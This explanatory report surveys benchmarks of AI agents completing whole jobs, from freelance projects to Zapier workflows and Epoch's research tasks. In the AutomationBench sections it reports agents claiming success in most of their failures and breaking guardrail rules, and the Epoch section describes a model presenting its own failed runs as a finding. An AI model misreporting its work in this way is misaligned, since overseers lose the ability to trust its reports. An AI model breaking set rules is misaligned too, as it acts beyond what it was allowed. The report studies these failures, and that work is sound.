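GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that asked questions, completing 67% of the jobs. Agents typically stopped asking when the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

Agents also ask about things that don't matter. In each of Tang and colleagues' 43 planning tasks, a simulated operator knows several facts that aren't in the records. Some change the best plan, and others sound just as important but make no difference. For example, it might matter that one van must be back by 10:00, but not that another must be back by 10:40. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar facts that didn't. Across all four models,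 58% to 98% of first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had every fact. The four included GPT-6.1 Sol but not the strongest models available.

This test is harder than working in an office in one way, because the operator won't answer a general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" But real people can be less helpful than simulated ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Tests with simulated users may therefore make it too easy for agents to recover from mistakes.

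In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They supplied the missing information at different points in 84 of Pu and colleagues' incomplete tasks. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal had a 40% success rate over three attempts. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through raised it only to 44%. In a separate trial where models decided for themselves whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

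Li and colleagues also found that it was better to ask questions before writing code. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the jobs that way, but only 26% when it could keep asking while it wrote the code. They suspect that the agent confused new answers with assumptions it had already built into the code. But as HiL-Bench shows, an agent can't find many of the gaps in an instruction until it has started exploring the task.

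The agent should therefore explore without changing anything, then ask, then act. For Priya, it would read her HR record, the access list and past laptop orders, then send the manager its remaining questions in one message. While it waited, it would do only the steps that don't depend on the answers.

### What people learn on the job

An experienced HR officer also has tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down and often can't fully explain. Over the first few months, a new HR officer might learn that the finance director ignores emails but answers phone calls, that "by Monday" means by Friday afternoon, and which contracts tend to cause trouble at payroll. Much of this comes from small mistakes and colleagues' reactions to them.

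Trinh and colleagues argue that people and organisations will always have some knowledge that no model can infer from its environment. HiL-Bench can't show this, because each of its obstacles has one exact solution that the simulated colleague can give on request. TiGanEval comes closer, because its simulated user doesn't know some of the requirements either and discovers them only when the finished work causes a problem.

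After such a complaint, the eight models Liu and colleagues tested met the requirement on the next attempt 37% to 59% of the time. The most common failure was to fix the reported case without working out the rule behind it. A good employee told that Priya's name was wrong on her pass would also check the payroll record.

An agent must also remember what it learns. Because its weights normally stay fixed after release, the harness has to store the experience.

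The simplest way for an agent to remember what it learned is to keep a file of notes, which it updates after each job and reads before the next. If the file outgrows the context window, a search program can select the relevant notes (a method called retrieval), but it may miss a note that describes the same problem in different words. A longer context window leaves room for more notes, though the agent may overlook some of them. A bad note can also lead the agent to repeat a mistake. For example, if it records that the surname field accepts a full stop, it may enter one for every employee who has only one name.

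*Learning on the Job* (2026) finds that agents with fixed weights can learn from the feedback they receive in ordinary use, and that experience stored by one model helped others. An employer could therefore keep the stored notes when it changes models, whereas an HR officer who leaves takes much of this knowledge with them.

Notes are one way to achieve continual learning, in which a system keeps learning over a long series of tasks while retaining what it already knew. Another is to update the model's weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses 16,125 grading criteria to test agents on realistic office work, and identifies continual learning as a key challenge for current harnesses. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes similar tests in software engineering, forecasting and strategy games.

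Updating the weights is difficult because fine-tuning on documents can teach a model facts without teaching it to use them. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, found a way to transfer this skill. They fine-tuned a model on one set of documents, used reinforcement learning to teach it to use them, and recorded how the reinforcement learning changed the weights. They then added this change to a copy of the model fine-tuned on different documents.

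A 7-billion-parameter model treated this way correctly answered 56.9% of questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see, compared with 47.0% for the best earlier method. The same technique raised success with software tools by an average of 10.3 points, including in categories where the model had received no reinforcement learning.

That is useful transfer, but a model that gets 43% of such questions wrong can't replace a notes file. Each update also risks erasing something else the model has learned. An HR officer can read a notes file, correct it and delete what it contains about Priya, none of which is easy with a model's weights.

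### Whether a longer instruction would solve the problem

The manager could instead write a full specification. Complete requirements raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 6% to 75%, although a quarter of the jobs still failed.

But somebody has to write the specification, and that may be much of the original work. Li and colleagues compiled their complete requirements with the help of GPT-6 Astra, which analysed the messages clients and freelancers exchanged during the real projects. Of the requirements that emerged after the initial request, on average 31% came after the first quarter of the conversation. Many clients probably couldn't have written the whole list at the start, let alone a manual like the one Cursor's agents had for SQLite.

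The manager's single instruction would then become a document about laptops, access rights, approvals and names. This is close to the process definition that a workflow engine needs, which general AI was supposed to make unnecessary. The document could be much shorter, though, because it would not need a branch for every case, as a process definition does. It would only have to state the intended result and the facts specific to the company, since a capable agent can get the rest from records and common practice.

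Whether the document is worth writing depends on how often the company will use it. If it takes five hours to write and saves 20 minutes of questions per new employee, the company recovers the writing time after 15 hires. A university that hires 200 people a year would reach that number in about a month, and a firm that hires ten would need a year and a half. For a one-time job, such as moving to a new office, answering the agent's questions as they come up may be quicker.

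Even a good specification goes out of date, and it won't cover temporary problems such as a pass printer that broke this morning. After onboarding each new employee, the agent could propose changes for an HR officer to approve, based on the questions it had to ask. Correcting a draft is usually easier than writing one, and the officer might spot an error about something they would never have thought to write down.

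## How many whole jobs AI completes today

Since late 2025, several organisations have tested how often agents finish whole jobs rather than single steps or exam questions. In autumn 2026, the best models finished between 12% and 54% of the jobs, depending on the test. Both the jobs and the definition of "finished" vary widely between tests.

### Freelance projects

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released one of the broadest of these tests in October 2025. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents real projects that freelancers had already completed. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the developers collected 550 projects from freelancers on Upwork and kept 240. Each includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per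 project, and a minority of very long projects raised the average to 28.9 hours.

The work includes architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. In one project, the client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with its stone replaced by one with a different cut. The developers left out projects that involve physical labour, direct contact with clients or results that take a long time to judge. Much of Priya's set-up would not qualify, because somebody has to talk to her and hand her a laptop.

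Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Scale Labs reports that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the early work failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time.

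### From 6 projects to 38

The best agent at the launch, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, the best rate was more than six times as high:

| Date | System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Maximum budget per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $30 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | $50 |
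| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | $150 |

Fable 5 initially scored 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges could evaluate only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The final score covers all 240.

The latest figure is 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, which would be about 99 projects. It deserves more caution than the others because Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, doesn't list it on its leaderboard and still ranks Fable 5 first. The judges, budget and harness may have been different.

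The harness had changed considerably by July. The first agents worked either through a command line or by operating a screen, with extra tools for making images, speech and video. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much better-equipped setup. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, and both could also operate a full desktop with over 30 professional programs. They had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip when they needed one.

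Some of the rise since October 2025 must come from these changes, but we can't tell how much because nobody has published a score for one of the original models in the new set-up. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of progress in the models themselves, since both ran in Claude Code. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but its tokens cost about twice as much, so it could use about one and a half times as many tokens. With 240 projects, a score near 16% has a margin of error of almost 5 percentage points.

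These agents aren't necessarily cheap. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with an average of about $600 for a freelancer's project. The real cost was probably lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the budgets so that most projects wouldn't reach the limit. The client would still have to inspect about six pieces of work to find one worth accepting.

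### Longer projects weren't harder

METR's time horizons rely on the idea that tasks are harder for AI when they take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the freelance projects, where success rates were about the same or slightly higher on projects that had taken the professional longer.

This is probably because the projects come from so many fields. Within programming, a ten-hour task tends to be harder than a one-hour task. But current models can produce some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, while they still can't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly. Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 projects, so its success rate at any given project length is a rough estimate, and a weak link between length and success could still exist. Priya's employer can't assume that an agent will manage her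 set-up just because an HR officer could do it in an afternoon.

### Critics and AI judges

The July set-up also included a second agent, the critic, which reviewed each result as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety added it after noticing that agents overrated their own work. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief. The first agent then revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center says this improved results but doesn't say by how much.

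The critic evidently didn't catch everything. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to see if it could replace them. This judge was an agent that opened both versions of the work in the right programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about as much work by four earlier systems as people did. They then tried it on two newer models:

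| Work by | Human judges accepted | AI judge accepted | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The AI judge mostly ranked the models in the right order, but it found almost no difference between the two new ones. Human judges accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's work than of GPT-5.5's, while the AI judge accepted only 5% more.

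The Center for AI Safety blames the AI judge's weakness with professional software. To notice the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D project and look at the shapes, and an agent that can't build a good 3D model may not be able to inspect one well. The critic loop may also have contributed to the AI judge rating the work higher than people did, because the newer models had already revised it to satisfy an AI critic.

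Human judges aren't perfectly reliable either. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on one set of results from GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional tasks. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often. This gap is much smaller than the one the Center for AI Safety found, but average agreement can hide a bias in favour of particular models. An employer that uses an AI judge should therefore check the judge's decisions against human ones again whenever the employer changes the model that does the work.

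### Business workflows

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on jobs that are closer to Priya's first day. The tasks are based on workflows at Zapier, whose software connects office programs. A task may require the agent to work in several programs, find the right functions and follow a company policy that the instruction doesn't mention.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one task in detail. The agent works in a simulated company with customer records, emails and spreadsheets. It must mark the Meridian Corp Platform Deal as won and tell the right team, after checking the customer's category, converting the currency if necessary and looking for serious open complaints.

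The company's records contain several traps. Three customers have names beginning with "Meridian". The spreadsheets list two exchange rates and two categories for the customer, and only the newest entries are right. The rule about whom to notify is in an old email. A critical complaint, filed under the customer's parent company, means that the support team must also be told about the deal.

When the agent stops, a program checks the records it has left behind:

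| The program checks that | The agent fails if it |
|---|---|
| The right deal is marked as won | Updates a customer with a similar name |
| The executive team has an email with the customer's category and the value, $156,000 | Uses the old exchange rate or category |
| The support team has the same details | Misses the parent company's complaint |
| Three other teams have received nothing | Emails everybody to be safe (this covers three separate checks) |

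The agent has to pass every check, and its own account of what it did doesn't count. It also can't ask questions, so it has to find every missing fact in the records. This method avoids the problems of AI judges, but it works only for jobs whose result is a set of records.

### From one workflow in ten to one in two

In April 2026, the best model completed 9.9% of the workflows in Zapier's AutomationBench, according to Mostly Serious' *What AutomationBench Says About AI Work* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports November scores of 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. This is very fast progress, even if Zapier changed the test between April and November.

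The model named on the leaderboard doesn't always do all the work. Anthropic's safety filters block some requests, which another model then handles. When Zapier tested Fable 5.1, an older model handled about 40% of the tasks. Fable 5.2 also ran with this fallback available.

By early December, newer models led in several departments:

| Department | Best model | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
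| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.0% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon | 68.0% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65.0% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 59.0% |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46.0% |
| HR | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.3% |

Even if a company chose the best model for each department, the models would complete only about 58% of these workflows on average. HR, which would handle most of Priya's set-up, has the lowest score.

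A department's rank in the table may change, though. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes an independent run of the same test in July, in which the models completed about a third of the individual objectives in finance, the hardest department, and about 60% in support and operations. Five months later, finance was near the top and support near the bottom, although the two leaderboards score the work differently.

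Artificial Analysis separates objectives, which the agent has to achieve, from guardrails, which are rules it mustn't break along the way. Claude Fable 5 achieved 73% of the objectives, but only 48.6% without breaking a guardrail, so about a third of the objectives it achieved involved a broken rule. Every model broke some guardrails, with averages ranging from 0.46 to 1.26 violations per task.

Agents also often report success when they have failed. In one analysis by Zapier, a Claude Opus model reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. Some agents processed part of a list and then wrote a summary as if they had finished it. Others stopped when their first search found nothing, or looked for a fact only in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet.

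### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?*, from February 2026, describes a first attempt in which the researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that staff had done, and the agents failed all three.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended this to five categories of work, including graphic design, research planning, and coding and data analysis. They scored each result against the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

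Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise such work if an employee submitted it. Someone has to find and fix each mistake, which may take nearly as much skill as doing the task. The score also doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating these jobs, since they may have met mainly the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

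GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that would be hard to spot from the final report alone. In a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do.

In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic using many examples of Epoch's house style. It produced a chart cluttered with information, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one. The models generally did better when the task was clearly defined than when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment.

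Epoch now partly automates one step, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, so Hong and colleagues removed this task from the test. Removing it sensibly keeps the test useful, but it also means the average covers only work that AI can't yet do well enough. The share of Epoch's work that AI can do could therefore keep rising while the score stays at 65%.

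Newer models haven't changed the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up dated 17 November, tested six models, including the two in its title. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Long professional tasks

The research firm SemiAnalysis released an even harder test, GDPx, in November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology, law and finance. Under30CEO reports that the best model at launch completed 12% of the work, and that nearly every model scored zero in both law and finance.

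Finance is one of the highest-scoring fields on AutomationBench and one of the lowest-scoring on GDPx, but the two benchmarks' finance tasks have little in common. In the GDPx example, an investment fund is buying most of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Some scores in security, biology and alignment are low because safety filters stopped some models from doing the work at all.

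By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead on GDPx, although Kan and colleagues found it weak at software engineering. The cost of such work is also falling quickly. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks, where Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost per task. However, OpenAI ran Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting, and the score includes credit for unfinished work.

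### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how well agents do the tasks that its own researchers give them. It began publishing this kind of information in September with *Research acceleration* (2026), which argues that the public needs to know how advanced AI is speeding up research inside the companies that build it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing progress, but Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) notes that its chief scientist called at the same time for the industry to slow down.

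A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

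The researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the tasks aren't a fair sample of their work. People tend to delegate what they expect an agent to handle, which raises the success rate. But as agents improve, people probably give them harder tasks, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate the progress.

The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models. Another company would pay closer to list price, and few employers would spend that much to help one HR officer.

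### Four meanings of success

| Test | A job counts as done if | Who decides | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | The work is at least as good as the professional's | Three people, by majority | 15.8% on the public leaderboard |
| AutomationBench | Every record is right and no forbidden change has happened | A program | 53.9% |
| Epoch's tasks | The work meets the standard for an employee | Epoch | No model meets it (65% of criteria on average) |
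| OpenAI's research tasks | The agent finishes without help | OpenAI, by estimate | 46% |

The order of these scores is weak evidence of which work is hardest, because the grading methods differ. Epoch's 65% might fall to nearly zero under the Remote Labor Index's method, because none of the tasks met the standard. Zapier's scores would rise if it gave partial credit, since an agent that passes five of six checks now gets none.

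A strict pass rate is the more useful score for judging whether AI can replace a workflow, because somebody has to find and finish whatever the agent left undone. In a survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University, 40% said that in the past month they had received low-quality AI work that they or a colleague had to redo. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports an estimated loss of $9 million a year for an organisation with 10,000 workers.

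Even a strict pass doesn't show that the agent would succeed on the same job again. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test on all five attempts. An employer that runs the same workflow every week needs to know how consistently an agent succeeds, but most tests of whole jobs don't measure this.

### What went wrong

Lack of skill explains many of the failures on the Remote Labor Index. Scale Labs analysed the first models and found that 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality, such as childlike drawings. The agents had the brief and all the files, so missing information was probably not the main problem. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for a jeweller. A better harness might not have improved the prongs much.

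AutomationBench is nearly the opposite, because changing a record and sending an email are easy for a current model. The agents failed because they didn't find the right facts or didn't notice they had more to do. Missing context also seems to explain much of the difficulty of the GDPx deal, which had 2,000 files. It may also explain Epoch's cluttered chart, since a designer at Epoch has learned over time what the organisation likes. At OpenAI, some failures came from the ambiguous requests and broken tools that Naam had to adjust for.

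Coordination is harder to separate out because most of these tests don't depend on several agents working together. But a single agent can still fail to coordinate its own work. In 14.8% of the failed freelance projects, parts of the result didn't match. For example, a house's design changed from one picture to the next. An agent makes the same kind of mistake if it puts one name on Priya's pass and another on the payroll.

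Poor checking made all of these problems worse. Over a third of the failed freelance projects were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early, and 17.6% had technical faults such as empty or corrupt files. (The categories overlap.) Opening the file would have revealed many of these faults. GPT-6 Astra could also have looked at the blank answers in its experiment before drawing conclusions from them. Better checking wouldn't have made the ring look professional, but the AI working on it could have told the client that it wasn't finished.

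The HR score on AutomationBench is the closest available guide for Priya's employer. If the best model set up 100 new employees at that success rate, it would get something wrong for about 57 of them. If it also reported false success as often as GPT-5.4 did, it would tell the employer that about 48 of those 57 set-ups had succeeded. Real set-ups should go better, since Zapier builds many traps into its tasks and most new employees have ordinary names and up-to-date records.

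Like Zapier's test, the script that checks Priya's records at step 10 can look for things that mustn't have happened, such as a second laptop order, a welcome message to the wrong Priya or access to other people's salaries.
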